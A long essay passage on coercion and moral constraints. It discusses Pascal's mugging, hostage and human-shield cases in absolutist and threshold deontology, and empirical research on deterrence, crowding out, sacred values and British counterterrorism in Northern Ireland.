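Capping the value of outcomes and discounting small probabilities protect an agent only against Pascal's mugger, whose threat depends on vast stakes and remote chances. The other threats involve ordinary numbers and probabilities, as when a gunman holds fifty hostages.

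Counting future threats doesn't clearly settle whether to pay the mugger, because paying and refusing could each lead to enormous harm. One reader of Yudkowsky's post warned that once word got around, anyone who named a big enough number could control a person who took such threats seriously. But losing her wallet every night would still be a smaller loss than the harm the mugger describes. She has a better reason to refuse if paying would attract muggers who then threaten other people, since each new threat adds a tiny chance of vast harm.

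A policy of refusing to give in to blackmail protects an agent against threats but not against offers. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a later blog post, makes this point about Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's versions. Someone who has committed herself to ignoring blackmail can dismiss Yudkowsky's stranger, who makes a threat, but her commitment doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal a bargain that is excellent by Pascal's own figures. Pascal would also have to welcome any other muggers who made similar promises.

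A disposition to refuse deters only villains who know about it and believe it will hold, as with a government's promise never to pay ransoms. The villain in HOSTAGE has reason to doubt that it will hold, since the utilitarian would save 49 lives by abandoning the disposition. Critics ask why someone who adopted the disposition to save lives should keep to it if a villain takes the hostages anyway and refusing would lead to more deaths.

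In the secret version of HOSTAGE, a utilitarian who judges each act separately should shoot the enemy. She could refuse public threats and give in to secret ones, but if villains knew that utilitarians did this, they would make their threats in secret. Even if each threat stayed hidden, the general pattern could become well known, so a villain's decision to make a secret threat may depend on how the villain expects people like her to respond. The exception is a villain who would have taken the hostages regardless of the expected response and will never threaten anyone again. Refusing that villain would lead to fifty deaths without deterring anyone.

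## Moral agents who refuse to cross certain lines

A utilitarian who faces the HOSTAGE threat in secret should shoot the villain's innocent enemy. A constraint-keeping agent still refuses, because she will not kill an innocent person whatever the consequences.

Philosophers call people with such constraints deontologists, who disagree about how firm the constraints are. Some treat them as absolute. *Deontological ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Other deontologists allow exceptions to avoid a catastrophe.

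### Removing an option from the choice

The yielding condition treated a constraint as a very large C, where C is how bad the agent considers complying. That gives the right answer for ordinary threats, but it misdescribes how an absolutist decides. If C were a billion and p − q were 0.4, any weighted harm above 2.5 billion would make the agent yield, and Pascal's mugger could easily threaten one that large. An absolutist instead rules out the forbidden acts before comparing her options, then chooses the best of those that remain.

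Suppose an absolutist has three options in HOSTAGE. She can shoot the enemy, causing one death; refuse and do nothing, causing fifty; or refuse and try to negotiate, after which she expects thirty. A utilitarian would shoot, but the absolutist rules that out and negotiates. If the villain seizes five hundred people instead of fifty, both of her remaining options become much worse, but she still won't shoot. No threat can make her kill, however large or credible it is. The threat still influences her, because it makes her negotiate when she would otherwise have done nothing.

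Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), prompted by American conduct in Vietnam, describes this way of thinking. He writes that many people feel something has already gone wrong when certain measures are "admitted into consideration", before anyone has weighed them. He presents absolutism as a limit on utilitarian reasoning. An absolutist tries to do as much good as she can, provided she doesn't have to commit murder to do it.

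Nagel drew on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who opposed Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. Truman had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed civilians to make their government surrender. Anscombe (1956) argued in *Mr. Truman's Degree* that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is always murder. In a letter quoted by the Integrity Project (2015), she complained of a prevailing doctrine that no kind of action is "simply excluded" from consideration.

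Whether a threat can force someone to break a moral constraint depends on how the constraint is worded. Nagel points out that nobody could consistently keep an absolute rule against bringing about an innocent person's death, because sometimes an innocent person will die whatever one does. A threatener can create that situation at will. Nagel therefore takes absolutism to forbid doing certain things to people, rather than bringing about certain results. For example, someone who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients hasn't killed the other. The target of a threat like HOSTAGE can always obey a rule of this kind by declining to act.

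### Demands that break no constraint

The same narrowness leaves the absolutist open to other demands. She will pay a ransom for the fifty hostages as readily as an altruist would, and the villain can then use the money to hire a killer.

A villain can also ask for help that falls short of killing. If he knows the absolutist won't shoot his enemy, he can demand the enemy's address instead. If her only constraint is against killing people herself, she will probably give it to him, since one person will die instead of fifty. A wider constraint against helping a murderer would stop her, but he could then demand only that she not warn the enemy. She can't solve this with an absolute rule against ever allowing a murder, because that rule would leave her with no permitted option whenever he arranged for someone to die either way.

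Bazargan's bank robber demands that others stand aside, and will kill a dozen hostages if anyone interferes. An absolutist can stand aside without doing anything to anyone, so she has the same reason to comply as everyone else. Bazargan also thinks standing aside is easier to justify than killing on the villain's behalf. In his view, the villain's evil intention adds weight to a harm only when the person being coerced causes that harm herself, and he does not think someone who merely fails to prevent a robbery or murder has caused it.

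### Refusing to kill and minimising killings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick contrasted a "utilitarianism of rights" with a theory that treats rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done" (both phrases are quoted on a University at Buffalo course page). A utilitarian of rights tries to minimize the total number of violations, and some people who talk about rights as if they were inviolable really hold this view. A side constraint limits what each person may do, even if someone else will commit more violations as a result.

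Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* describes a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to save ten others from dying in a riot. A utilitarian seems to have to recommend the execution, though its other effects might outweigh the ten lives. If the rioters would murder the ten, a sheriff who wants to minimise murders also has a reason to execute the man, since one murder is fewer than ten. A mob that wants someone dead can therefore control this sheriff by threatening to kill more people, but not a sheriff who treats the man's right as a side constraint. Rawling's *Deontology* draws the same contrast between a consequentialist who thinks intentional killings are bad, who may have to commit one to prevent many by other people, and an absolutist, who is forbidden to.

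An agent might try to minimise only her own killings and ignore everyone else's. This protects her from coercion in HOSTAGE, where the villain would be the one to kill the fifty. But Bazargan observes that a villain could threaten to force her into a position where she will commit ten harms later unless she commits one now. If she cares about her lifetime total, she should comply.

Another of his cases shows how this could happen. A bomb-maker has carelessly lost a bomb in a populated area, and the villain, who knows where it is, will reveal the location only if she kills his enemy. If deaths from the bomb would count as killings by her, she can reduce the number of people she kills by murdering the enemy. An absolutist refuses to commit this murder, even to prevent later deaths for which she will be to blame.

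### The price of a threshold

Many deontologists find absolutism unacceptable when enough lives are at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes their compromise, which forbids killing an innocent person to save two or three others but permits or even requires it to save some larger number.

To coerce such an agent, a threatener must endanger at least that many people. Suppose she will kill one innocent person only if this saves at least 1,000 others. A villain with fifty hostages cannot make her kill, though he could coerce an altruist who would kill one person to save two. A villain with 1,000 hostages can make her kill, provided she is certain that he will murder them if she refuses and free them if she complies. If refusing raises the chance of their deaths by only 40 percentage points, and she counts expected lives, he needs 2,500 hostages. Her threshold protects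 her from almost every kidnapper, but not from someone who has hidden a nuclear weapon in a city.

Another drawback of publishing the threshold is that a villain then knows how many people to seize. If it were secret, he would have to guess. If reaching the threshold makes the killing mandatory, the target is as trapped as a utilitarian, but if it makes the killing only permissible, she may still refuse, so the villain can't be sure of getting what he wants.

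Nagel accepts something close to a threshold. He thinks people should keep absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". A threatener can't easily provide extreme certainty, because the harm depends on what he decides to do later. He could make the harm more certain by setting a timer that only his enemy's death can stop. Nagel also denies that such pressure justifies crossing the line, and says the act "does not become all right". This matters to the person who crosses the line but not to the threatener, whose enemy is killed whether or not the act is justified.

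Critics say that any threshold is arbitrary. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) summarises Alexander's worry that thresholds look like foreign additions meant to save the theory from devastating counterexamples. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, and a villain with 999 hostages demands that someone shoot the villain's enemy, the shooting would be murder, but the villain can make it permissible by seizing one more passer-by. Some defenders propose setting the number by asking what most people think, but the answer would have to be public, so villains would know it too.

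### Human shields

A constraint can also give a wrongdoer a means of control that wouldn't work on an altruist. In Bazargan's case SHIELD, a villain wants to kill an innocent enemy and knows you will shoot her if she tries. She grabs three children and holds them in front of her, so you can stop her only by shooting through them. If you hold your fire, the enemy dies and the children go free.

Bazargan claims that a committed absolutist "certainly wouldn't comply" with the villain in HOSTAGE, ALLEY or SHIELD. This is true of HOSTAGE but not of SHIELD, where the villain wants you not to shoot. A constraint against killing the children therefore requires you to do what she wants. The cases differ in who would do the greater killing if you refused, since the villain would kill the fifty in HOSTAGE but you would have to kill the three yourself in SHIELD.

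If shooting the villain would put three children at risk to save only one person, an altruist would hold her fire, and so would an absolutist who won't do anything that directly kills an innocent person. If the villain is about to murder fifty people and is hiding behind one child, the altruist shoots, but the absolutist lets the fifty die, so a mass murderer can protect himself from her with a single hostage.

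She could adopt a narrower constraint based on the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. The doctrine sometimes permits causing a death as a foreseen side effect of pursuing an important enough goal, even if causing that death deliberately would never be permitted. The child's death is arguably a side effect, because the shooter would be delighted if the bullet missed the child. But the narrower constraint gives less protection in ALLEY, where a passer-by can save thirty children by throwing a bomb towards the villain's enemy without intending to kill her.

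| Agent | HOSTAGE: fifty die unless you kill one | ALLEY: thirty die unless you throw the bomb at one | One child shields a killer of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial altruist | kills, as the villain wants | throws it, as the villain wants | shoots |
| Will not kill an innocent person intentionally | refuses | may throw it, as the villain wants | may shoot |
| Will not directly kill an innocent person, even as a side effect | refuses | does not throw it | holds fire, as the villain wants |

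Each agent in the table gives the villain what he wants in at least one case, so a villain who knows which kind he faces can choose a method that works on that agent.

Deciding what counts as a side effect is difficult too. Nagel imagines an air force that bombs a whole village of a hundred people, twenty of them guerrillas. It might say that it was attacking the area where the guerrillas were and that the other eighty deaths were side effects. Nagel thinks the bombers clearly slaughter the civilians, and he distrusts the doctrine because it can be used to make this defence. Anscombe accepts that careful attacks on munitions factories aren't murder, even though they will kill some innocent people. But she says that when the only way to hit a target is to attack something that includes large numbers of innocent people, their deaths are not accidental and the attack is murder. An army that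 followed her rule would give its enemies a strong reason to hide in crowds.

A villain can also exploit an absolutist's uncertainty about whether an act will kill an innocent person. If she refuses every act that has any chance of doing so, he can protect an arms store by hinting that somebody may be inside. She also can't drive to work, because driving carries some risk of killing someone. Suppose she accepts risks below 1 per cent. He can then demand that she press a button with a 0.9 per cent chance of killing someone, and repeat the demand until she has pressed it a hundred times. By then the chance that she has killed at least one person is about 60 per cent. She could refuse by considering the total risk of the series, but only if she realises early enough that he will keep repeating the demand.

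Armed forces have responded differently to human shields. In May 1995, after NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition depot in Bosnia, Bosnian Serb forces seized several hundred United Nations peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO stopped the strikes, then began a much larger bombing campaign at the end of August, after the Serbs had released the captives. In Vietnam, by contrast, American aircraft attacked villages where commanders suspected guerrillas were hiding, even though, as Nagel notes, most of the casualties were reportedly women and children.

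These cases don't isolate the effect of a moral constraint. Many of the peacekeepers came from NATO countries, whose governments had reasons of loyalty and domestic politics to protect them, while the Vietnamese villagers were foreigners to the people bombing them. The cases also don't show how often shields deter attacks in general. Counting attacks on shielded sites would miss those that commanders considered but never ordered.

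Using civilians as shields works best for a side that cares less about them than its enemy does. Bazargan thinks this makes the tactic unfair as well as dangerous, because the wrongdoer benefits from other people's respect for a rule he is breaking.

### What refusal costs

The obvious objection to absolutism is the number of people who die because of it. *Consequentialism and Side Constraints* (2009) examines five ways of defending absolute side constraints in high-stakes cases and finds all of them inadequate. Anscombe's critics put the objection more bluntly, asking her whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people from a frightful disaster, or a million if a thousand wasn't enough.

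She replies in part that people who claim to have only two options have often ruled out the others themselves. She agrees that the atomic bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, given the conditions at the time. But those conditions included the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender, and the Allies could have offered Japan terms. An agent who has ruled out murder has a strong motive to look for such alternatives. The reply is weaker in HOSTAGE, where the villain sets the conditions and the target may be unable to change them.

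Critics also accuse absolutists of caring more about clean hands than about other people's lives. Nagel answers that murder can stain a person's hands only if there is already something wrong with murder, so the wish to stay clean can't be the basic reason for refusing to kill. He suggests that the reason may lie in what one could say to the victim. A rescuer can tell someone he leaves in a burning building that he has to save the others, but a torturer can't offer his prisoner a similar justification for pulling out his fingernails. Nagel admits that this idea needs more work, since a utilitarian would offer the prisoner a justification and expect a reasonable man to accept it. He also allows that another person's actions might leave an innocent agent with no way to avoid guilt.

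Predictable refusal also deters some threats. Suppose villains have a hundred opportunities to make the HOSTAGE threat, and always carry it out if the target refuses. If the target always complies and they make every threat, a hundred people die. If the target always refuses, fifty people die for each threat the villains still make, so refusal saves lives only if it prevents more than 98 of the hundred threats. If each villain held three hostages instead of fifty, preventing 67 would be enough. Predictable refusal is therefore less likely to save lives the more the threatened harm exceeds the harm the villain demands.

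Like a utilitarian's disposition to refuse, a constraint prevents threats only if villains know about it and believe it will hold. Suppose a villain values his enemy's death at 100 and the effort and risk of taking hostages at minus 20. The threat is worth making if he sees more than a 20 per cent chance that his target will comply, so he will go ahead even if he is 70 per cent sure that she is an absolutist. If he is right about her, the hostages die. He also has to know exactly which acts she refuses to commit, or he may threaten her over one of them. If he does know, he may instead demand something her constraint allows, such as giving him the enemy's address.

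An absolutist's refusal should at least be easier to predict than a utilitarian's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes consequentialists who judge acts by rules or character traits as trying to mimic the attractive parts of deontology. A utilitarian might follow a rule of refusing in order to deter threats, but the absolutist never refused for that reason, so she has no reason to change her mind if deterrence fails. She also won't kill anyone because of a bluff, whereas a utilitarian who believes the bluff will kill an innocent person for nothing.

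But the villain can't tell which kind of person he is dealing with. Nagel thinks few people are completely immune to either utilitarian or absolutist intuitions, and that someone may feel both very strongly. A villain who agrees has reason to doubt anyone who claims she would let fifty people die rather than kill one.

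## How people respond when punishment or payment meets a moral conviction

Most people who pass an unattended handbag don't weigh its likely contents against the risk of arrest, because stealing it doesn't occur to them. An absolutist rules out killing in much the same way, before she compares her options. If people with ordinary consciences treat ordinary crimes like this, the threat of punishment matters only to the minority who consider committing them.

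### The moral filter

The criminologist Per-Olof Wikström's situational action theory divides a crime into two stages. A person first sees the crime as something he might do, then decides whether to do it. His moral beliefs and the moral standards of the people around him can rule out the crime at the first stage. Fear of punishment affects only the second, so it can't influence someone who doesn't see the crime as an option.

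*Deterrence Perceptions, Self-Control Ability and the Moral Filter* (Hirtenlehner and Leitgöb, 2024) adds self-control to the theory. It proposes that when the moral filter is weak, penalties matter most to people with poor self-control, since others can resist temptation without help. In a survey of adolescents' shoplifting, those who thought they would be caught stole less. This relationship was stronger among those with poor self-control, but mainly if their moral filters were also weak. An earlier survey of 891 young adolescents in Halmstad, Sweden, found that the perceived risk of getting caught had a stronger effect on those with weaker moral beliefs.

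A teenager who has shoplifted ten times without being caught will probably conclude that the risk is low, so surveys like these can make a result of offending look like a cause. *An experimental test of Situational Action Theory of crime causation* avoids this problem by giving 3,088 people in Germany a scenario about selling prescription drugs illegally, and randomly varying the penalty, the chance of detection, the profit and what other people thought of it. Personal morality affected whether people saw the crime as an option, and deterrence made them less willing to commit it. Because the scenario was imaginary, their answers may not match what they would actually do.

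An experiment with real cheating gave the opposite result. In *For whom does deterrence affect behavior* (2017), 223 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had a chance to cheat. Threats seemed to have more influence on people low in moral disengagement (the habit of finding excuses for one's own wrongdoing), on those with more self-control, and on those more inclined to follow rules. The moral filter predicts that such people would need threats least.

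The size of the threat may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Suppose three people could each gain 10 by cheating, and each cheats if that gain exceeds their moral aversion to cheating plus the expected penalty.

| Person | Moral cost of cheating | No threat | Threat worth 4 | Threat worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few scruples | 2 | cheats | cheats | stays honest |
| Some scruples | 8 | cheats | stays honest | stays honest |
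| Firm conviction | 15 | stays honest | stays honest | stays honest |

The small threat changes the behaviour of only the person with some scruples, because her conscience has already brought her close to not cheating. Comparing her with the first person would suggest that threats work better on moral people, while comparing the first person with the third under the larger threat would suggest the reverse. A warning in a minor online task is probably closer to the small threat. Shoplifting is serious enough that many adolescents would rule it out, as the third person rules out cheating.

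These results may have other explanations. A warning may deter a conscientious person by telling her that something she thought was harmless counts as cheating, rather than by frightening her. The disagreement about self-control may arise because impulsive people ignore a punishment that comes later, while very self-controlled people were never going to offend. The result may also be unreliable, because 223 people is a small sample for comparing subgroups. An experiment that varied the size of the threat and measured how wrong each person thought the act was could distinguish between some of these possibilities.

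### A fine for late parents

The table assumes that threats don't change the three people's moral costs. But a penalty might weaken the conscience it is meant to support. Economists call this crowding out, which happens when an outside reward or punishment reduces a motive the person already had for doing the same thing. In the yielding condition, C is the cost of complying, which is low or even negative for someone who wants to obey anyway. Crowding out raises C, so a threat can increase the left side of the condition and still produce less obedience.

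The best-known evidence comes from a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Gneezy and Rustichini describe in *A Fine is a Price* (2000). The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. The economists recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were ten or more minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, when monthly fees were 1,400 shekels. After twelve weeks the centres cancelled the fine, and the economists kept recording for another four weeks.

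| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled after the fine was introduced, and they did not fall when it ended. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, but came to treat the fine as a price for extra time, which they could buy with a clear conscience. The price was also reasonable, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

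Gneezy and Rustichini themselves put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Lateness rose gradually over three or four weeks, as one would expect if parents were testing how much the centre would tolerate.

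A hypothetical parent can illustrate both explanations. The inconvenience of being punctual has a weight of 20 for her. At first, her guilt about being late has a weight of 14 and her vague fear of expulsion 8, which together are just enough to make her punctual. The fine adds 10, but it removes the fear and reduces the guilt to 6. The total is now 16, so she comes late. When the centre cancels the fine, only the 6 remains, and she is still late. A fine of 20 would have made her punctual, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have worked.

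The Haifa result comes from ten day-care centres in one part of the city, which is a narrow basis for a general rule about fines, and it has proved hard to reproduce. When researchers later put a similar case to online survey participants, fines made them less willing to arrive late. Their answers returned to the original level when the fine ended, and they showed very little sign of weakened moral motives. A question about tax reporting produced the same pattern. The surveys suggest that the Haifa result depends on circumstances nobody has yet identified, but they don't refute it, because people may predict their own behaviour badly.

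### What a sanction tells people

Fehr and Rockenbach, in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003), studied crowding out in a more tightly controlled experiment. An investor and a trustee each started with 10 units of money. They played only once and never learned each other's identity. The investor could send any part of her money to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled what she sent. She also said how much she wanted back. The trustee could then return any amount, so a purely self-interested trustee would keep everything.

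In some games the investor could also announce that the trustee would lose 4 units if he returned less than she had asked. That should make a self-interested trustee return up to 4 units, but no more.

| | No fine available | Investor chose the fine | Investor declined the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of players | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Average amount returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
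| Share of the tripled amount returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Trustees returned the least when the investor threatened them with a fine and the most when the investor could have threatened a fine but didn't. Investors who declined to use the fine also sent more, which explains some of the difference. After adjusting for the amounts sent and requested, the threat of a fine was associated with a drop of about 4.6 units in the amount returned. Investors chose whether to threaten a fine, so this is weaker evidence that the threat caused the drop than random assignment would have given.

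The fine did much more damage when the investor's demand was greedy. Investors who asked for enough to end up richer than the trustee got back 22 per cent of the tripled amount if they backed the demand with the fine, compared with 60 per cent if they made a similar demand without it. When investors asked for an equal split or less, the fine reduced the share they got back from 43 to 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that sanctions destroy goodwill when they seem selfish but leave it mostly intact when they seem fair. In a second experiment, they showed 50 new investors the results of the first, and 34 still chose the fine, apparently because they cared more about punishing cheats than about the money.

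A fine can also have the opposite effect when there is less goodwill to lose. In a version of the game with players from different ethnic groups, the fine made trustees more trustworthy towards investors from other groups.

The wording of a threat may matter for the same reason. Some psychologists argue that a sanction works less well when authorities say its purpose is to deter, perhaps because people infer that the authority distrusts them. Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2019), in *Content Matters*, tested a related idea by asking people to sign a promise not to cheat before a task in which they could lie. A promise that appealed to morality made people more honest, a neutral promise had no effect, and a neutral promise that also threatened punishment made people less honest. Most of the drop in honesty came from people who scored high on psychological reactance, the tendency to resist restrictions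 on their freedom.

### The church tax

Unlike these experiments, *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) measures how committed people were before anyone threatened them. Protestants in a metropolitan region of Bavaria owe their local church between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income. The church is allowed to check their payments against income-tax records but had never done so, and members can donate by paying more than they owe. Anyone who paid therefore did so for some reason other than fear of being caught.

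About 21 per cent of members paid at least what they owed. More than nine in ten of the rest paid nothing. Becker's self-interested offender therefore described most of these taxpayers well, but not the fifth who paid in full.

The economists then randomly varied the letters that the church sent to more than 35,000 members in 2012. Some letters announced a 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of an audit, and others stated that there would be none. Previous evaders threatened with an audit were almost 30 per cent more likely to increase their payment than those told there would be none. Most still paid nothing, so the share of the tax they failed to pay fell by only about 3 per cent. The size of the announced probability made little difference. A letter that threatened a 50 per cent chance of an audit only if the member paid €10 or less had a much stronger effect, because it offered better assurance,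 in the sense used earlier, that members could escape the threat by paying slightly more.

The threats had no significant effect on people who had already been paying in full. This is what the moral filter predicts, and it is evidence against crowding out, which would have made them pay less. In the published version of the study, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) conclude that there was no crowding out.

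J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that some letters offered taxpayers a chance of a cash prize or recognition in a newspaper. These rewards led previous donors to give more but made previous evaders 16 per cent less likely to increase their payments, perhaps because a reward made a compulsory tax look optional.

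A similar trial in a Catholic district did find crowding out, but only among people whose commitment was weak. The Catholic Church there had always collected its local levy as a donation, although it was legally a tax, and only about 9 per cent of members paid. For *Do Norms on Contribution Behavior Affect Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke sent almost 40,000 people letters that described the levy in different ways. They measured each person's motivation by their payments over the previous eight years.

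| Previous payments | Told it was legally a tax but treated as voluntary | Told it was a compulsory tax |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | no change | no change |
| Occasional | paid less | no overall change |
| None | no change | paid more |

The least committed of the occasional payers were about 19 per cent less likely to pay when the letter called the levy a tax than when it called it a donation. Calling it compulsory seems to have weakened their goodwill too, but the stronger obligation made up for the loss. Average payments across the whole sample barely changed, which hid both effects.

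These results suggest that the Haifa parents resembled the occasional payers more than the regular ones. Many may have been punctual out of mild courtesy, which a small fine displaced. But the sums were small, and people can avoid the German church tax by leaving the church, so larger taxes may not work the same way.

Evidence from other taxes gives little reason to fear that threats will do more harm than good. Across more than 40 randomised trials, letters about audits and penalties raised compliance by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than appeals to morality did. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) found that both approaches made small firms in a middle-income country pay more payroll tax, and that the extra revenue was 50 per cent greater with a high audit probability than with moral appeals.

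### Offering money for something sacred

Taxpayers and punctual parents believe that following the rule is right. Someone who believes it would be wrong to comply with a demand is harder to coerce. Psychologists have studied this mostly through sacred values, which people refuse to weigh against money. A person who holds such a value may be insulted by even a generous offer to trade it away.

Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They described hypothetical peace deals in which the respondent's side gave up something that many respondents held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Each person saw one of three versions:

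- a deal that contained only the compromise
- the same deal with a material benefit added, such as money or a life free of political violence
- the same deal with a symbolic concession added, in which the other side gave up something that it held sacred

A self-interested agent should prefer the second deal to the first, since it contains everything in the first and more. But people who held the issue sacred reacted to the second deal with more anger or more support for violence. The symbolic concession reduced their opposition, although it brought them no money. People who did not hold the issue sacred did not show this pattern.

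In the earlier notation, the sweetener raised C. Giving up land for peace is a painful loss, and accepting payment for it also makes the person someone who sold it. A symbolic concession lowers C because a compromise is less humiliating when the other side makes one too. In *How Words Could End a War* (2009), Atran and Ginges describe making similar offers to Musa Abu Marzouk, then the deputy leader of Hamas. He rejected a deal without a right of return, and became angry when they added generous American aid. When they mentioned an Israeli apology for the events of 1948, he said it would be an important beginning but not enough. He also wanted something done about lost houses and land, so a symbolic concession could start a negotiation with him but not settle it.

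All of these were offers, which test a conviction less severely than threats do, because someone who refuses money is no worse off, while someone who defies a threat may lose his home or his life. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) tested both in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. They asked Iranians about deals in which Iran would give up nuclear energy, some with economic rewards for accepting and some with economic punishment. For a small minority who regarded nuclear energy as sacred, rewards and punishments both increased anger and disapproval. The researchers did not find this for nuclear weapons. Iran's programme was fairly recent, so a value doesn't need centuries of tradition to produce this reaction.

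Even here the punishment was hypothetical. Someone who says that sanctions would only make him angrier has not lost his job because of them, and he would not be the one deciding whether to give up the programme. If sanctions make 10 per cent of a population more defiant and the other 90 per cent slightly more willing to compromise, their effect depends on which group the government listens to or fears.

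### Saying no and meaning it

People also have reasons to exaggerate how firmly they hold a value, because calling it non-negotiable strengthens their bargaining position and impresses their friends. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, found that many people who called a value absolute made exceptions after trying to think of counterexamples, or when the harm to the value was small and unlikely. The people who made these exceptions were not absolutists of the kind Anscombe admired.

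In *The price of your soul*, Berns and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would disavow their convictions for real money. Participants in a brain-scanning experiment chose between pairs of opposed statements about themselves, some trivial and some moral. They could then bid in an auction for up to $100 to sign the statement they had rejected. When participants refused to sell at any price, their brain activity while considering the statement had tended to be greater in regions the researchers associate with following rules than in regions they associate with weighing costs and benefits. Because the money was real, the refusals show that some people will actually turn down money, not just say they would. They are weak evidence of what the same people would do if offered a million dollars or threatened with a gun.

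The anthropologist Scott Atran, who worked on the studies of Israelis, Palestinians and Iranians, calls the most committed people "devoted actors". They combine a sacred value with identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a threat to the group feels like a threat to oneself. For *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model* (2016), Sheikh, Gómez and Atran surveyed 260 Moroccans in neighbourhoods known for producing jihadist volunteers. Those who were fused with a close group of friends and also regarded Islamic law as sacred expressed the most willingness to make major sacrifices. The researchers found a similar pattern among Spaniards who regarded democracy as sacred, after reminding them of jihadist terrorism.

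In *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension of human conflict*, Gómez and colleagues (2017) interviewed people who had fought against Islamic State in Iraq and surveyed thousands of people in Spain. The most committed were ready to abandon their families for their values and thought an army's spiritual strength mattered more than its weapons.

If that readiness is real, a devoted actor may hold out even when someone threatens his relatives, unlike the group-motivated agent in the first table. A threatener could still hold his cause hostage, as Trager and Zagorcheva propose, but the devotion that makes this threat serious may also make him fight harder to remove it.

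Interviews with fighters are better evidence than students' answers to questionnaires, because the fighters had risked their lives. But the fighters are a selected group, since soldiers who decided the cause wasn't worth dying for may have gone home before anyone interviewed them. Nobody measured how the remaining fighters would respond to an offer or a specific threat.

Even devoted actors are open to some kinds of influence. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (Hamid et al., 2019) reports brain scans of men in Barcelona who supported a militant group linked to al-Qaida. When the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for sacred values, they showed less activity in regions associated with weighing downsides than when they rated ordinary values. Some of those regions became active again in men sensitive to their peers' opinions when they saw that their peers had given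 different ratings. A friend's view that a cause is not worth dying for may therefore influence such men more than an enemy's death threats.

### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland provides evidence of what committed people did, rather than what they said. From the late 1960s, republican groups, chiefly the Irish Republican Army (IRA), used violence to try to end British rule there. In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) tested whether republican attacks between 1969 and 1992 became more or less likely after each of six British measures.

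- In the Falls Curfew of July 1970, soldiers sealed off a Catholic district of Belfast and searched houses for weapons.
- From August 1971 to December 1975, the authorities interned suspects without trial.
- In Operation Motorman, which began in July 1972, thousands of troops retook districts of Belfast and Derry that republicans had closed off with barricades.
- From 1976, the government treated newly convicted paramilitaries as ordinary criminals and gave local police more of the army's work.
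- At Loughgall in May 1987, soldiers ambushed an IRA unit and killed eight of its members and a passing civilian.
- In Gibraltar in March 1988, soldiers shot dead three unarmed IRA members whom the authorities suspected of planning a bombing.

The gap between attacks should have lengthened after each measure if deterrence worked, and shortened if the measures provoked a backlash. LaFree and colleagues tested this with a hazard model, which estimates how the risk of another event changes over time. Only Operation Motorman was followed by a significant fall in the risk of attacks. Taken together, the results for the other five measures supported backlash more than deterrence.

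Operation Motorman is doubtful evidence for deterrence too. The troops removed the barricades behind which the IRA had been storing weapons and organising, so attacks may have fallen because they were harder to carry out. That would be what Schelling called brute force rather than deterrence. The IRA had also lost some public support ten days before the operation, when its bombs killed nine people in Belfast in a single afternoon.

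The evidence for backlash also has weaknesses. Governments tend to introduce harsh measures when violence is already increasing, so attacks might have become more frequent even if nobody had been interned. The timing of attacks also doesn't show who carried them out or why. As with Israel's house demolitions, several things changed at once, and their effects are hard to separate with only six measures from one conflict. But if harsh measures were a strong deterrent, more than one of the six should have been followed by fewer attacks.

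The policy of treating paramilitaries as criminals shows how conviction can make punishment less effective. Losing a privilege gives a burglar in prison a reason to behave better, but republican prisoners saw themselves as soldiers, and to them wearing a prison uniform meant denying what they had fought for. Many refused and wore blankets instead. In 1981, ten prisoners starved themselves to death in a campaign to be treated as political prisoners, and the government had few further penalties that would frighten men prepared to do that.

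### Conviction on either side of the rule

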